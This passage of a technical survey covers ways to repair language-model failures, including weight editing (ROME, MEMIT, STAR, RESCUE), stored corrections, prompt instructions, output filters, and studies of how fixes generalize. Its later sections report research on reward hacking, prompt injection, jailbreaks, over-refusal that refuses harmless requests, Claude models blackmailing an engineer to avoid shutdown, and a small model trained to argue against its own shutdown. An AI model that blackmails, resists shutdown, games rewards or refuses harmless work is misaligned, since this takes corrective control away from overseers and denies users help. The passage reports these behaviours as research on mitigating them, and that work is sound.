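Part of the advantage over plain choices may come from the different loss used for the models in the last three rows, or from their earlier supervised training on the rewrites. CH-Wang and colleagues found that direct preference optimization on the step-by-step pairs could make the model's output collapse, so they chose a variant meant for nearly identical pairs. They did not check that each step improved the answer, and the annotators rarely marked the same passages. The study measured which answers people preferred, so its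 scores do not show how many factual errors the training removed.

### Training on collections of failures

Automated search can supply failures faster than annotators can mark them. Huang and colleagues trained two models on failures found by their search tool, ProbeLLM, and mixed in questions the models had already answered correctly to preserve their existing abilities. They used GRPO with eight answers per question, and GPT-5.2 scored each answer 1 if it was correct and 0 if it was wrong.

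On difficult questions from ProbeLLM, both models improved as the training set grew to about 150 to 200 examples. Beyond that, the gains diminished, and with the largest sets scores fell slightly. Huang and colleagues suspect that many of the extra examples were near-duplicates that made the models overfit to narrow patterns. Scores on randomly chosen questions from ordinary benchmarks stayed stable.

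These results are encouraging, but the difficult test questions came from the same tool as the training questions, so they are not strictly a held-out test. Annotators also did not confirm roughly 6% of the reference answers. If the training data contain the same share, training would reward the model for a wrong answer on about 12 of 200 questions, and the share is probably higher among the questions the model supposedly failed.

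In *Where RL Breaks* (October 2026), Wang and Chen look for what a model lacks when reinforcement learning leaves failures behind. They searched the reasoning that models wrote during training for short phrases that tend to occur in failed attempts. In a model of about a billion weights working on school arithmetic problems, these phrases included "Let's recheck" and "there's a mistake". Attempts containing one of the model's failure phrases succeeded 24% of the time, compared with 44% for other attempts. In larger models working on harder problems, the phrases named particular operations, such as "the inverse of A" in matrix algebra. A phrase marks a point from which the model rarely reaches the right answer, but it doesn't necessarily cause the failure.

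Reinforcement learning did little about these points. Over 210 training steps on the arithmetic problems, overall accuracy rose from 0.2% to 47%, but the share of attempts that contained a failure phrase stayed between 5% and 7%. This is a milder form of the all-wrong group problem, because the model can learn how to continue after "Let's recheck" only from its own successful continuations, and it produces few of them. Yet for 46% of the affected questions, another attempt was correct.

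Wang and Chen therefore made the repair before reinforcement learning. They searched one model family's pretraining text for the failure phrases and extracted about 2,000 tokens around each match, for a total of 35 million tokens. They continued pretraining on this text and then repeated the reinforcement learning with the same settings. For comparison, they did the same with an equal amount of text found by searching for neutral phrases such as "step 1".

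The targeted text gave better final accuracy than the neutral text in 10 of 11 settings, but the gains were small. In the most careful test, which averaged three runs on the arithmetic problems, accuracy was 38.2% with targeted text, 36.2% with neutral text and 37.4% with no extra text. The 0.8-point gain over no extra text is within the variation between repeated runs, which is about one point. Most of the other settings had only one run, and in one of them, a mixture of mathematics and general knowledge, both kinds of extra text gave worse results than no extra text. When the amount of text was increased from 35 million to a billion tokens, one model's average score before reinforcement learning fell from 40.5% to 18.8%.

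The effect on individual phrases varied far more. When a 4-billion-weight model mentioned "the inverse of A" in an attempt, it never succeeded before the repair and succeeded half the time afterwards. However, the phrase appeared in 56 attempts before the repair and 2,219 after, so the two success rates probably cover different questions. In the small arithmetic model, "Let's recheck" became nearly four times as common, but the success rate of attempts containing it rose only from 5.6% to 6.3%. Wang and Chen's explanation is that text can teach a model how to invert a matrix, but to recheck its work, the model also has to find what went wrong in its own answer to a new question.

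## Fixes without retraining: edited weights, stored corrections and written instructions

Training on corrected answers adjusts weights throughout the model, and the developer must run tests to find out what else has changed. *Model editing* instead alters only selected weights, without a normal training run, to change one piece of behaviour. A developer can also leave the weights alone and give the model extra text to read before it answers, or add a program that checks the answer afterwards.

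### Editing one fact with ROME

GPT-2 XL, an older model with 1.5 billion weights, completes "The Space Needle is located in the city of" with "Seattle". *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (Meng, Bau and colleagues, 2022) describes a method called Rank-One Model Editing, or ROME, that can make such a model answer "Paris" by changing a single matrix of weights.

They first had to find where the model looks up the fact. They ran it three times on each prompt: once normally, once with random noise added to the subject's name, and once with the same noise but one intermediate result restored to its normal value. If restoring that result brings back the right answer, the result probably carries the fact. Across 1,000 facts, the noise lowered the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points on average. Restoring a single result in layer 15, at the last token of the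 subject's name, recovered 8.7 of those points. Most of the effect came from the middle layers' feed-forward modules, which process each token separately, and little came from attention, which passes information between tokens.

ROME treats the second matrix in such a module as a store of keys and values. The key k is a list of numbers that the module computes from a subject such as "Space Needle". The matrix W turns it into another list, the value Wk, which later layers use to produce facts about the subject. An edit takes three steps:

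1. Compute the key k\* for the Space Needle, averaged over 50 short random texts that end with its name.
2. Search for a value v\* that makes "Paris" the probable answer when it replaces the module's output. The search penalises changes to the way the model continues "Space Needle is a", so that the tower remains a tower.
3. Change W so that k\* produces v\*, while disturbing the values of other keys as little as possible.

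The last step needs no search, because it has an exact solution:

Ŵ = W + Λ(C⁻¹k\*)ᵀ, where Λ = (v\* − Wk\*) / ((C⁻¹k\*)ᵀk\*).

Ŵ is the edited matrix, and C summarises which keys occur in ordinary text, estimated from a sample of Wikipedia. Multiplying Ŵ by k\* gives exactly v\*. For any other key k, the old value shifts by

(v\* − Wk\*) · (C⁻¹k\*)ᵀk / ((C⁻¹k\*)ᵀk\*).

The fraction measures how much the two keys overlap. It is 1 for the Space Needle itself and 0 for a subject whose key does not overlap with the Space Needle's.

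If we ignore C and use a matrix with just two numbers, (2, 5), a Space Needle key of (1, 0) gives a value of 2. Changing that value to 10 turns the matrix into (10, 5). A subject with the key (0, 1) keeps its value of 5, but one with the key (0.6, 0.8) goes from 5.2 to 10, because 60% of the change carries over. Real keys are much longer, and C helps by steering the update away from directions that many ordinary keys share. Even so, editing one subject tends to change the values of subjects that resemble it.

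### What counts as a successful edit

Researchers usually test an edit in four ways. Suppose the edit moves the Space Needle to Paris. The *success* test checks whether the model gives the new answer to the prompt used for the edit. The *paraphrase* test asks for the same fact in other words. The *unrelated facts* test checks whether other answers have stayed the same, and is hardest when it covers similar subjects, such as other landmarks in Seattle. The *consequences* test checks whether the model also places the Space Needle in France and omits it from a list of Seattle's landmarks.

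Meng and colleagues built a test collection of 21,919 false statements, chosen because the model would not already have learned them. They edited 7,500 of these statements into GPT-2 XL, each into a fresh copy of the model. In the first two columns below, an edit passes if the new answer is now more probable than the true one. In the last column, it passes if the true answer is still more probable than the new one for similar subjects.

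| Method | Success | Paraphrases | Similar subjects |
|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 22.2% | 24.7% | 78.1% |
| Fine-tuning one layer | 100.0% | 87.9% | 40.4% |
| Fine-tuning with a limit on weight changes | 99.1% | 48.7% | 70.3% |
| ROME | 100.0% | 96.4% | 75.4% |

Fine-tuning either made the model give the new answer for subjects that should have kept the old one, or taught it little beyond the exact prompt. ROME mostly avoided both problems.

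ROME handled the consequences of an edit less well. Each edit works in only one direction, so the developer has to make a second edit to stop the model from naming the Space Needle as Seattle's iconic landmark. When the researchers changed the physicist Pierre Curie's field to medicine, the edited model wrote that he "was known for inventing the first vaccine", an achievement that fit the new profession but was not part of the edit.

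The method also suits only certain failures. A developer could write "strawberry has three r's" into a model as a fact about that word. But if the edit passed the test that answers about similar subjects stay the same, the model would still give its old count for "raspberry", even if that count was wrong. A narrow edit has few side effects, but it also leaves related errors uncorrected.

### From one edit to thousands

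ROME changes one fact at a time. Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2022), in *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer*, extended it to many facts at once with a method called MEMIT. It adds to a matrix the update

Δ = RK₁ᵀ(C₀ + K₁K₁ᵀ)⁻¹,

where K₁ contains the keys of all the new facts, R records how far their present values are from the wanted ones, and C₀ again represents the keys already in use. ROME forces its one new value to be exact. MEMIT finds the best compromise among all the new values and the old ones, and spreads the change over several layers.

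The difference is large when there are many facts. In GPT-J, a model with 6 billion weights, ROME edits made one after another worked well up to about 10 and got worse from 32. After 10,000, all three scores were close to 50%, no better than choosing at random between the old answer and the new one. MEMIT inserted the same 10,000 facts together with 98.9% success and 88.6% on paraphrases. Its score on similar subjects fell from 83.5% before editing to 73.7%, so inserting this many facts still did some damage. Fine-tuning had 99.4% success but left the model unable to write coherent text, a failure that these short tests of probability did not reveal.

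Users report new failures every week, so a developer rarely has them all at once. *Model Editing at Scale leads to Gradual and Catastrophic Forgetting* (2024) therefore examines MEMIT edits made to GPT-J one after another. Scores on similar subjects declined continuously, as with ROME, and some new edits failed. The gradual decline lasted much longer with MEMIT than with ROME, and a single MEMIT edit was less likely to disable the whole model.

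The equations suggest why a sequence of edits causes trouble. C comes from a fixed sample of text, so facts inserted by earlier edits get no special protection from later ones. Small shifts also add up. If each edit moves some other value by 1% of its size, 100 edits move it by about 10% when the shifts point in random directions, and by 100% when they all point the same way.

Later methods try to prevent this. AlphaEdit, for example, restricts each update Δ to directions that leave a chosen set of keys unaffected, so that Δk = 0 for every key k in the set. The matrix's output for those keys stays exactly the same, but the length of the key vectors limits the number of independent directions, so each additional protected key leaves less room for the next edit.

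### A repaired command with a new wrong word

In *A Semantic-based Optimization Approach for Repairing LLMs*, Gu, Chen and colleagues (2025) presented STAR, a method for correcting wrong tokens in computer code. STAR selects the columns of weights that contributed most to a wrong token and calculates a change that moves the model's internal numbers away from that token and towards the right one. They compared it with MINT, an earlier method that changes one column for each failure, and with ordinary gradient descent, which changes all the columns.

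In one example, StarCoder2-7B, an open model for code, was asked for a command that submits a job to a computing cluster and got four tokens wrong. For instance, it ended the command with "script.sh" instead of the reference answer's "job.sh". MINT and STAR, repairing the failures one after another, both corrected that word, but "job" then also appeared earlier in the command. With STAR, it replaced "nodes", which had been right before the repair. The same weights act at every position in a text, so a change that makes "job" more probable in one place can do so in others. When STAR repaired all four failures together, "job" still appeared where "path" belonged. Plain gradient descent got the whole command right in this example.

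Gu and colleagues also measured how far repairs spread. After each repair, they tested 9 cases that needed the same correct token as the repaired case and 14 that needed different ones. A generalization score of 1 means the repair helped the related cases as much as possible, and a specificity score of 1 means it did not disturb the others.

| Model and method | Generalization | Specificity |
|---|---|---|
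| CodeLlama-7B, MINT | 0.007 | 0.993 |
| CodeLlama-7B, gradient descent | 0.988 | 0.039 |
| CodeLlama-7B, STAR | 0.925 | 0.114 |
| StarCoder2-7B, STAR | 0.929 | 0.683 |

In CodeLlama, a repair either barely helped related cases or disrupted nearly everything else. STAR achieved a better balance in StarCoder2, but a developer could not have predicted which result they would get.

As with facts, repairing failures together usually worked better than repairing them one at a time. On a set of shell commands, StarCoder2 initially got 58.9% of tokens right. The share rose to 80.7% when STAR repaired the failures individually and to 99.0% when it repaired them in small batches. These tests used the same cases as the repairs, so they measure whether known failures went away but don't measure new ones.

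### Five repairs in sequence

In *RESCUE* (September 2026), Liu, Yu and colleagues described a method that falls between editing and fine-tuning. It searches for a *circuit*, a small set of weights that seems to produce a particular kind of error, and trains only those weights. They tested it on two models with about 8 billion weights each, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct.

The repair starts from questions that the model answered wrongly. Another language model corrects each answer, changing as little as it can. The software then freezes the weights and learns an on/off switch for every row in the feed-forward matrices, looking for rows whose removal corrects wrong answers without spoiling right ones. Reinforcement learning on the altered model's own answers refines the switches, and a final check turns rows back on if the repair still works with them on. Training on the corrected answers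 then changes only the rows that are still off.

The circuit for a single pattern of error in school mathematics, such as averaging scores after dropping the lowest, contained 0.26% to 0.74% of the rows. Just switching it off raised Qwen's accuracy on those questions from 0–4% to 76–94%, depending on the pattern. Switching off circuits of the same size that started from randomly chosen rows never raised accuracy above 30%, so the location of the change mattered.

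The researchers then repaired five patterns in sequence, applying each repair to the model produced by the previous one. Each pattern had 100 questions, and the two models had different patterns because they made different mistakes. The table gives accuracy with the selected rows switched off.

| Repair | Qwen, when repaired | Qwen, after all five | Llama, when repaired | Llama, after all five |
|---|---|---|---|---|
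| 1 | 93% | 99% | 95% | 91% |
| 2 | 100% | 99% | 87% | 79% |
| 3 | 97% | 89% | 100% | 94% |
| 4 | 94% | 91% | 99% | 99% |
| 5 | 76% | 76% | 100% | 100% |

No repair's score fell by more than 8 points after later repairs. ROME did much worse, but only after more than ten edits, so five repairs cannot rule out a similar decline. The scores also cover all 100 questions in each set, including the 80 in the training portion.

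After the five repairs, Liu and colleagues trained the selected rows and ran public tests. Qwen scored 75% on MATH-500, a set of harder mathematics problems, the same as before, while Llama's score fell from 48% to 42%. Llama's average over eight tests unrelated to the repairs dropped from 62.4% to 60.4%, and Qwen's barely changed. Each figure comes from a single run, so a change of a point or two means little, but Llama also lost six points on a test of multi-step arithmetic.

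The repairs generalized less than the first table suggests. When the researchers reworded the questions but kept the numbers and the method of solution, repairs using the circuits found on the original wording raised accuracy by an average of 46 points for Llama but only 15 for Qwen. With its circuit for averaging after dropping the lowest value switched off, Qwen got 94% of the original questions right but only 16% of the reworded ones. Searching for a circuit again on two reworded sets raised Qwen's accuracy to 95% on both, so the method could repair failures on the new wording once someone had collected examples of it.

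The repairs had much less effect on ordinary questions. All five patterns came from failures on GSM8K, a public collection of school word problems. Repairing them raised Qwen's average on the pattern sets from 1.8% to 90.8%, but its GSM8K score stayed at 80%. Llama's GSM8K score rose from 73% to 76%. The five failure modes may have been too rare in GSM8K to affect Qwen's score, or the repairs may have fitted the constructed questions too closely.

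A single repair trained on a mixture of failures did better. It corrected only about half of the known failures in Qwen's repair set, but GSM8K accuracy rose from 80% to 91%. With the mixed repair, Llama's GSM8K accuracy rose from 73% to 77%, and it scored 47% on MATH-500. LoRA, a standard form of fine-tuning, cut Llama's scores on the two benchmarks to 50% and 29% when trained on the same data. The variety of the training failures seems to have mattered more than how many of them the repair corrected.

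The gap between improvement on known failures and improvement in ordinary use was widest in medicine. On a set of medical exam questions that Llama had got wrong, a mixed repair raised its accuracy from 0% to 81%. Its score on the public test the questions came from stayed at 59%.

### A memory of corrections

A developer who does not trust changes to the weights can store the correction as text. The software then has to detect when a new question resembles an old failure. *Learning to Repair* (Tandon, Madaan and colleagues, 2021) describes an early system of this kind, FBNet, built around a model that wrote plans for everyday goals. One plan for seeing an alligator allowed "drive to the zoo" and "get in car" in either order. A user could respond with a general remark, "Get in a car before driving", without saying how to change the plan.

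A second model, the corrector, learned to turn such remarks into specific changes, for example moving one step ahead of another, while the original model that wrote the plans stayed unchanged. The system stored each faulty plan with its remark. When the original model produced a new plan, the system compared that plan's numerical representation with those of the stored plans. If the similarity reached 0.9, where 1 is a perfect match, the system passed the old remark and the new plan to the corrector.

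When given the right remark, the corrector made exactly the expected change to 38% of faulty plans, compared with 3.5% for a version that received no remarks. Many of the changes that differed from the expected ones were also acceptable, and after reading 50 of them, the researchers estimated that about 70% of all the corrector's changes were correct.

To test the memory, the researchers altered 72 plans, for example by replacing a bus with a train, or lifting blinds with opening an oven door. The system made the expected change 16.7% of the time with remarks retrieved from earlier cases, 6.9% without them, and 22.2% when the researchers supplied the right remark directly. The abstract gives lower headline gains, of up to 30 points for repair and up to 7 for avoiding similar mistakes. The test conditions were favourable because the earlier cases included a close match for every altered plan.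 An irrelevant remark reduced exact repairs to 3%, so retrieving a poor match can be worse than retrieving nothing.

The similarity threshold determines how widely a stored correction is applied. Suppose the memory contains the note "spell the word out before counting" for the question about "strawberry". A strict threshold might retrieve it only for other questions about r's in the names of fruit, while a loose one would also retrieve it for a question about the price of strawberries. As the memory grows, more questions have a relevant note, but there are also more candidates for the nearest match, and some of them may contradict each other.

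Another design from the same period, SERAC, sends questions about corrected facts through a separate set of weights and leaves the original weights unchanged. Meng and colleagues report that it had been demonstrated on at most 75 edits. Gu and colleagues object that memory-based fixes typically need an extra classifier, which developers have to retrain as the memory grows. FBNet avoided that retraining by using a fixed similarity measure, but it needed a trained corrector. Current chat models can follow a written note directly, so a similar system today needs only the memory, the search and a place in the prompt for the retrieved note.

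### Instructions and filters

An instruction in the system prompt is simpler still, because it is included in every conversation, so the software doesn't have to find a matching case. A developer might write, "When asked to count letters, write them out one at a time first." The weights stay the same, but the model computes its probabilities from the instruction and the question together, which can make a right answer much more likely, though not certain. The model may also fail to follow the instruction or apply it where it doesn't belong.

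Instructions are quick to add, so OpenAI tried one against GPT-4o's flattery before it began the slower rollback. But instructions also affect conversations that didn't need fixing. For example, Anthropic's instruction to keep answers shorter in Claude Code lowered a test score.

Each added instruction makes the prompt longer and can conflict with the others. Fifty instructions of 40 tokens each add 2,000 tokens to every conversation, most of them irrelevant to the user's question. They also form 50 × 49 / 2 = 1,225 pairs, and a developer would have to test every pair to know whether any two conflict. For example, "Keep answers brief" and "write the letters out first" are both sensible instructions, but the second makes answers longer.

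An *output filter* is a program that checks an answer before the user sees it. It may search for particular words or use another language model to classify the whole text. The software can then block the answer, have the model try again or substitute something else. For letter counts, the best substitute is the output of an ordinary program, which counts correctly in every word. But the software must first recognise that the question asks for a letter count, which is difficult because a rule that matches "How many r's are in strawberry?" may miss "Does strawberry have more r's than cherry?"

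A filter can also stop good answers, and for rare failures these false alarms may far outnumber the catches. Suppose that one answer in 10,000 is harmful, and that a filter catches 95% of harmful answers but also flags 1% of harmless ones. Out of a million answers, 100 are harmful. The filter stops 95 of them, along with about 10,000 harmless ones. Adding filters makes this worse. If each of 50 filters wrongly flags one harmless answer in 1,000, and their mistakes are independent, together they flag

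1 − 0.999⁵⁰ = 4.9% of harmless answers.

### Choosing between them

| Fix | Time to make | How to undo it | Reach | As the number grows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct edit (ROME, MEMIT) | Seconds per fact | Subtract the update | One fact, in various wordings | Damage to similar facts builds up |
| Circuit repair (RESCUE) | A search and a short training run | Restore the old rows | One pattern, less reliably when reworded | Some losses after five repairs |
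| Stored correction | As long as it takes to write a note | Delete the note | Questions that the search finds similar | More wrong or conflicting matches |
| Instruction | Minutes | Delete the sentence | Every conversation with that prompt | Longer prompts and more conflicts |
| Output filter | Minutes for a word list, longer for a classifier | Switch it off | Every answer that passes through it | False alarms add up |

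The times don't include testing, which often takes longer than the fix. MEMIT took 7.4 hours to edit 10,000 facts, less than three seconds each, but checking even one paraphrase and one neighbouring fact for every edit would require asking the model 20,000 more questions.

Edits to the weights are also hard to undo cleanly. A developer can subtract the matrix that an edit added, but any later edits were calculated with that matrix in place, so their values may be slightly off once it is gone. Notes, instructions and filters don't have this problem because they leave the weights unchanged. However, they protect only people who use the model through the developer's software, not those who download the weights of an open model.

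When a developer replaces the model, edits to the old weights are lost, and the new model may repeat errors that the edits had fixed. Stored corrections and written instructions carry over to the new model, whether or not they are still necessary. To find out which ones are, the developer has to remove them one at a time and test again, so a cautious developer may leave them all in.

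## What one fix changes beyond the case it was made for

A model that used to find two r's in "strawberry" may answer "three" every time after a fix. The reported case is then gone, but any of four things may have happened to the rest of the model's behaviour:

- The fix worked for "strawberry" alone, and the model still miscounts other words.
- The fix removed the whole failure mode, and the model now counts letters correctly in any word.
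- The new answer spread to words where it is wrong, so the model finds three r's in "cherry", which has two.
- An unrelated skill changed. For example, the model may follow formatting instructions less well. This can accompany any of the other three.

To tell these apart, a developer needs a held-out test with three groups of questions, and the old model's answers to all of them.

| What the fix did | New words the old model miscounted | New words the old model counted correctly | Unrelated tasks |
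|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed "strawberry" only | Still wrong | Still right | Same |
| Fixed all letter counting | Right | Still right | Same |
| Spread the answer "three" | Right only if the true count is three | Wrong unless the true count is three | Same |
| Changed another skill | Any of the above | Any of the above | Different |

As in training, the true counts have to vary, or a model that always answers "three" would pass.

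Conde, Martínez and colleagues (2025), in *Can ChatGPT Learn to Count Letters?*, ran much of this test on GPT-4o. They fine-tuned it on words paired with the number of r's in each, then tested it on 7,790 other words. They also trained two more versions, one on a's and one on m's. The table gives the percentage of test words that each version got wrong.

| Version | Counting r | Counting a | Counting m |
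|---|---|---|---|
| Original GPT-4o | 15.3% | 13.0% | 11.8% |
| Trained on r | 0.7% | 12.6% | 1.6% |
| Trained on a | 8.4% | 0.4% | 4.9% |
| Trained on m | 5.3% | 13.0% | 0.6% |

Training the model to count r's removed 95% of its errors in counting r's, 86% in counting m's, and only 3% in counting a's. Conde and colleagues suggest that the model learned how many r's each token contains. That could explain its success on new words, which reuse many of the same tokens. It doesn't explain the improvement with m, so the model must also have learned something that applies to several letters. Puzzlingly, training on a's helped with the other two letters, but training on r's or m's did almost nothing for a. Nobody could have predicted from the training data where the improvement would stop. The experiment tested only letter counting, so it cannot show whether any other skill changed.

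### A famous question is a poor test

On 28 April 2026, ChatGPT's official account on X announced that the chatbot could at last count the r's in "strawberry". Four months earlier, Dataconomy (2025) had reported that a new model, GPT-5.2, still answered "two". According to TechRadar's *ChatGPT just announced it can finally pass…* (2026), users quickly tried "cranberry", which also has three r's, and one got the answer "one". The reporter, using GPT-5.5, got "three" for "strawberry" and "two" for "cranberry".

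"Cranberry" has three r's, so a model that had only learned to answer "three" would have answered correctly. These errors fit the first outcome in the list, a fix for one word. An error that users found in GPT-5 in August 2025 fits the third outcome better. The model kept answering that "blueberry" has three b's, when it has two. Answers vary between attempts, so a few screenshots can't establish which outcome occurred in either case.

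The reporter guessed that OpenAI had hard-coded the answer for specific words, but a model could get "strawberry" right in several other ways. The question and its answer have been widely posted online since 2024, so the model may have memorised them in pretraining. The developer may have trained it on this question, added an instruction, or connected a program that counts letters. The model may also have learned to count. All of these produce the same answer, "three", and the more famous a failure becomes, the more likely it is that someone has dealt with it individually. A developer or outside critic learns more by testing words that nobody has posted about.

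### Ten failures and an automated researcher

The same kind of test works for more serious behaviour. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, asked whether AI agents could invent training methods that reduce a known failure, and whether the improvement would carry over to tests the agents had never seen. The first version, from August 2026, had a bolder title, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*.

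An alignment failure is behaviour that conflicts with what the developer or user intended, as opposed to a lack of skill. The study covered ten:

- sycophancy, and stating something the model "knows" to be false when a user applies pressure;
- claims that a supplied source does not support, and confident answers to questions the model cannot answer;
- social bias and violations of privacy;
- power seeking, and reward hacking, which means exploiting a flawed measure of success instead of doing what the user wants;
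- jailbreaks, in which a user disguises a harmful request, and prompt injection, in which the model obeys an instruction that someone has hidden in a document or a tool's output.

For each failure, the researchers chose an open model of about 2 to 7 billion weights that clearly had the problem. Five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 then worked on it in parallel for up to 48 hours, repeating these steps:

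1. An agent read a survey of earlier research and the other agents' results, chose a training method, and described it in a short paper.
2. A monitor, also running on Claude, checked the code. It rejected methods that used test data or copied answers from a stronger model.
3. The method trained the small model for about 30 minutes on one processor.
4. A separate program tested the trained model on three to five benchmarks, which are public tests with fixed scoring rules. The agent saw the scores but not the test questions.
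5. The agent posted the result for the others and began again.

The score for one benchmark was the share of the possible improvement that the method achieved:

c = (score after training − score before) / (1 − score before).

A model that went from 0.4 to 0.7 had closed half of the gap to a perfect score, so c was 0.5. The researchers combined the benchmarks with a geometric mean, (c₁ · c₂ · … · cₙ)^(1/n). Scores of 0.5 on three benchmarks give 0.5 overall, while 0.9, 0.9 and 0 give zero, although their average is 0.6. An agent therefore scored zero if its method left any benchmark unimproved. The evaluator also disqualified methods that clearly damaged general knowledge, school mathematics or the ability to follow instructions.

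The held-out benchmark for each failure tested the same weakness in a different form. For prompt injection, the agents worked with benchmarks that planted instructions in text, while the held-out benchmark had the model use tools. The top method improved the held-out score for all ten failures. The researchers also ran audits with a program called Petri, in which another language model invents a scenario, talks to the tested model for one, three or five turns, and tries to provoke the failure. Models trained with the selected methods did better than the untrained models for almost every failure and conversation length. The gains on the held-out benchmarks remained when the researchers applied the same methods to models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large.

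These results are evidence that training can correct failures in cases it did not include. The audits shared no scenarios with the benchmarks, and the agents could not have prepared for them by memorising answers.

In a side experiment on sycophancy, the training method strongly affected how much of the gap agents could close. When the researchers limited the agents to supervised fine-tuning on correct answers, they closed at most 6%, however they chose their data. They reached 19% when they could also add a term that pulls the model's probabilities towards those of a frozen copy of itself, and 26% with a free choice of methods. Each figure comes from one search on one small model, but a developer who only trains on better answers may be using one of the weaker fixes.

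Anthropic, where two of the three researchers work, reported that on deception the agents closed 85% of the gap and the human experts closed 20%. The comparison was uneven because the 28 experts had up to eight hours to write down an idea and could not revise it after seeing results, while the agents' figure is the best of roughly 150 attempts.

Picking the best of many attempts also inflates the winning score. If 150 methods were equally good and each measured score had a random error with a standard deviation of 3 points, the top-scoring one would, on average, appear about 8 points better than it was. The held-out benchmarks and audits are less exposed to this problem because the agents did not optimise against them, although the researchers used the held-out score to decide which of the leading methods to audit.

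Audits of two failures suggest that the last gains on the benchmarks may have mattered little. Petri scores run from 1 to 10, and lower is better. For deception, the untrained model scored 7.5, a method near the middle of the agents' ranking scored 5.4, and the winner scored 5.7. For prompt injection, the untrained model scored 8.7, a mid-ranked method 2.5, and the winner 2.1. The audits covered only four methods per failure, so they may have missed a slow improvement.

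### One benchmark was not enough

The agents' fixes carried over when they had to satisfy several benchmarks at once. Chen and colleagues then removed that requirement. One team, working on prompt injection with a single benchmark, closed 71% of the gap on it. On the two other prompt-injection benchmarks from the main experiment, the winning method closed 2% of the gap on one and −12% on the other, where the model did worse than before training.

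A larger trial on jailbreaks had the same result. Three teams of eight agents each tried to stop one small model, Phi-4-mini, from helping with disguised harmful requests. The teams differed only in the benchmark that scored them. They trained and tested 453 methods in total, and every team improved on its own benchmark. The researchers then ran each team's winning method on three other tests of refusal. Scores improved on one test and got worse on the other two, and each team's average score changed by no more than 0.03 on a scale from 0 to 1.

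Any of these teams could have reported a successful fix, and held-out questions from the same benchmark would have supported the claim. Models trained to refuse a request have often complied when it was simply reworded. A shortcut that works on one benchmark is less likely to work on several that differ in wording, disguises and scoring.

The jailbreak trial also measured *over-refusal*, which means turning down harmless requests. A model can get a perfect score on a test of only harmful requests by refusing everything, so using such a test alone would have given the agents a strong incentive to make the model useless. The researchers therefore checked each model on harmless requests too, and disqualified it if it helped with fewer than 58% of them. On one benchmark, methods that failed this check had closed 80% of the gap, compared with 29% for those that passed. On another, the figures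 were 95% and 43%. In the worst case, the model helped with only 6% of harmless requests.

The main experiment included only problems that already had several public benchmarks, and only models that showed those problems often enough to measure, so it left out the failures that are hardest to fix. Chen and colleagues list unknown and rare failures as the first obstacle for future work, because an agent cannot optimise a score that doesn't exist. They did not test whether the improvements persist after extensive further training on other tasks.

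The small size of the models is a lesser concern. In an early trial, Claude Sonnet 5 wrote training data for a much larger model, an unfinished version of Claude Opus 4.8. Training on about 2,400 examples raised that model's alignment score in the audits to 65%. The released version, which had Anthropic's full alignment training, scored 72%. However, Sonnet 5 was optimising the audit score itself in this trial, so the audits were no longer a held-out test.

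### Examples and reasons

A developer can also choose whether the corrected answers explain their method. An answer to a letter-counting question about "strawberry" might give only the count, or it might add, "I write out the letters first, because I can't see them inside a token." If the model learns the reason, it might apply the method to other words.

Anthropic tested this idea on a failure its researchers had found in 2025. In fictional scenarios, Claude models acting on their own with access to company e-mail sometimes blackmailed an engineer to avoid being shut down. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) first generated thousands of scenarios with similar temptations and fine-tuned Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 transcripts in which the model did not give in. This only reduced the rate of bad behaviour from 22% to 15%, averaged over tests of blackmail, sabotage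 of research and framing someone for a crime.

The researchers then generated new answers to the same kind of scenario with an added instruction to think carefully about ethics, and removed the instruction before training. The model again acted correctly in these transcripts, but now it also discussed its reasons. Training on these answers reduced the rate to about 3%, and training on a larger set reduced it to about 1%.

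Both sets resembled the test, so the researchers also tried quite different data, in which a user faced an ethical dilemma and Claude gave advice based on the principles in its *constitution*, Anthropic's document about how the model should think and behave. About 3 million tokens of this advice worked as well as 85 million tokens of the temptations. The advice set also gave the best overall results on a broader automated audit, where training on the temptations had brought no improvement.

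Anthropic's released models show the same pattern. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was trained on the artificial temptations, almost never blackmailed anyone in the test. According to Kutasov and colleagues, it still misbehaved in unfamiliar situations far more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which was not trained on them. The two models also differ in other ways, so this comparison is weaker evidence than the experiments. It does show how a fix can make a test less useful, because after training close to the test, a good score is only weak evidence of good behaviour elsewhere.

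It is less clear that the reasons themselves made the difference. The most important step in preparing the advice data was Claude's final rewrite of each answer to fit the constitution. Without it, the rate of bad behaviour was 19%. The rewrite could have improved many things about the answers besides their reasoning.

de la Fuente and Conmy (2026), in *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models*, tried to isolate the effect with a much simpler habit. They fine-tuned Qwen3-4B, a small open model, to put its final answer in a box, using only mathematics questions. Then they asked it for gift ideas, facts and technical instructions.

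| Training answers | Boxed answers to other questions |
|---|---|
| Boxed answers only | 10.3% |
| Boxed answers after "I always put my final answer in" a box | 94.5% |
| Boxed answers after a neutral sentence that does not mention boxes | 62.5% |

With examples alone, the model learned to box mathematical answers. Adding the stated rule led it to box nearly everything, even when the researchers excluded the boxed answer from the loss, so that the model was never directly trained to produce it. The model may simply learn to write the rule first and then continue consistently with it. But the neutral sentence "This is one question from a larger set of problems" had more than half as much effect, and other filler sentences ranged from 21.5% upwards. The researchers have no explanation for this. Some of the benefit of "reasons" may therefore come from adding a sentence, whatever its content.

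Including reasons in training answers also spreads bad habits to new situations. In another experiment, de la Fuente and Conmy trained a small model to argue against its own shutdown. The version trained on answers that stated the model's personal stake in continuing resisted most strongly across 36 new scenarios. In one scenario, it was a university help-desk assistant and kept recommending itself when the user wanted only a short note about an incident.

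How a fix generalizes also depends on the model's earlier training. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained models on documents about a written set of principles before fine-tuning the models. Two models given identical fine-tuning could then end up with different values, depending on which principles the documents described. A developer who reuses an earlier fix on a new model therefore can't assume it will generalize the same way.

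### The goblins in ChatGPT

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes how the company's models began habitually mentioning goblins, gremlins and similar creatures in metaphors. This is the best-documented case of a reward affecting behavior outside its intended setting, and the side effect was mostly harmless.

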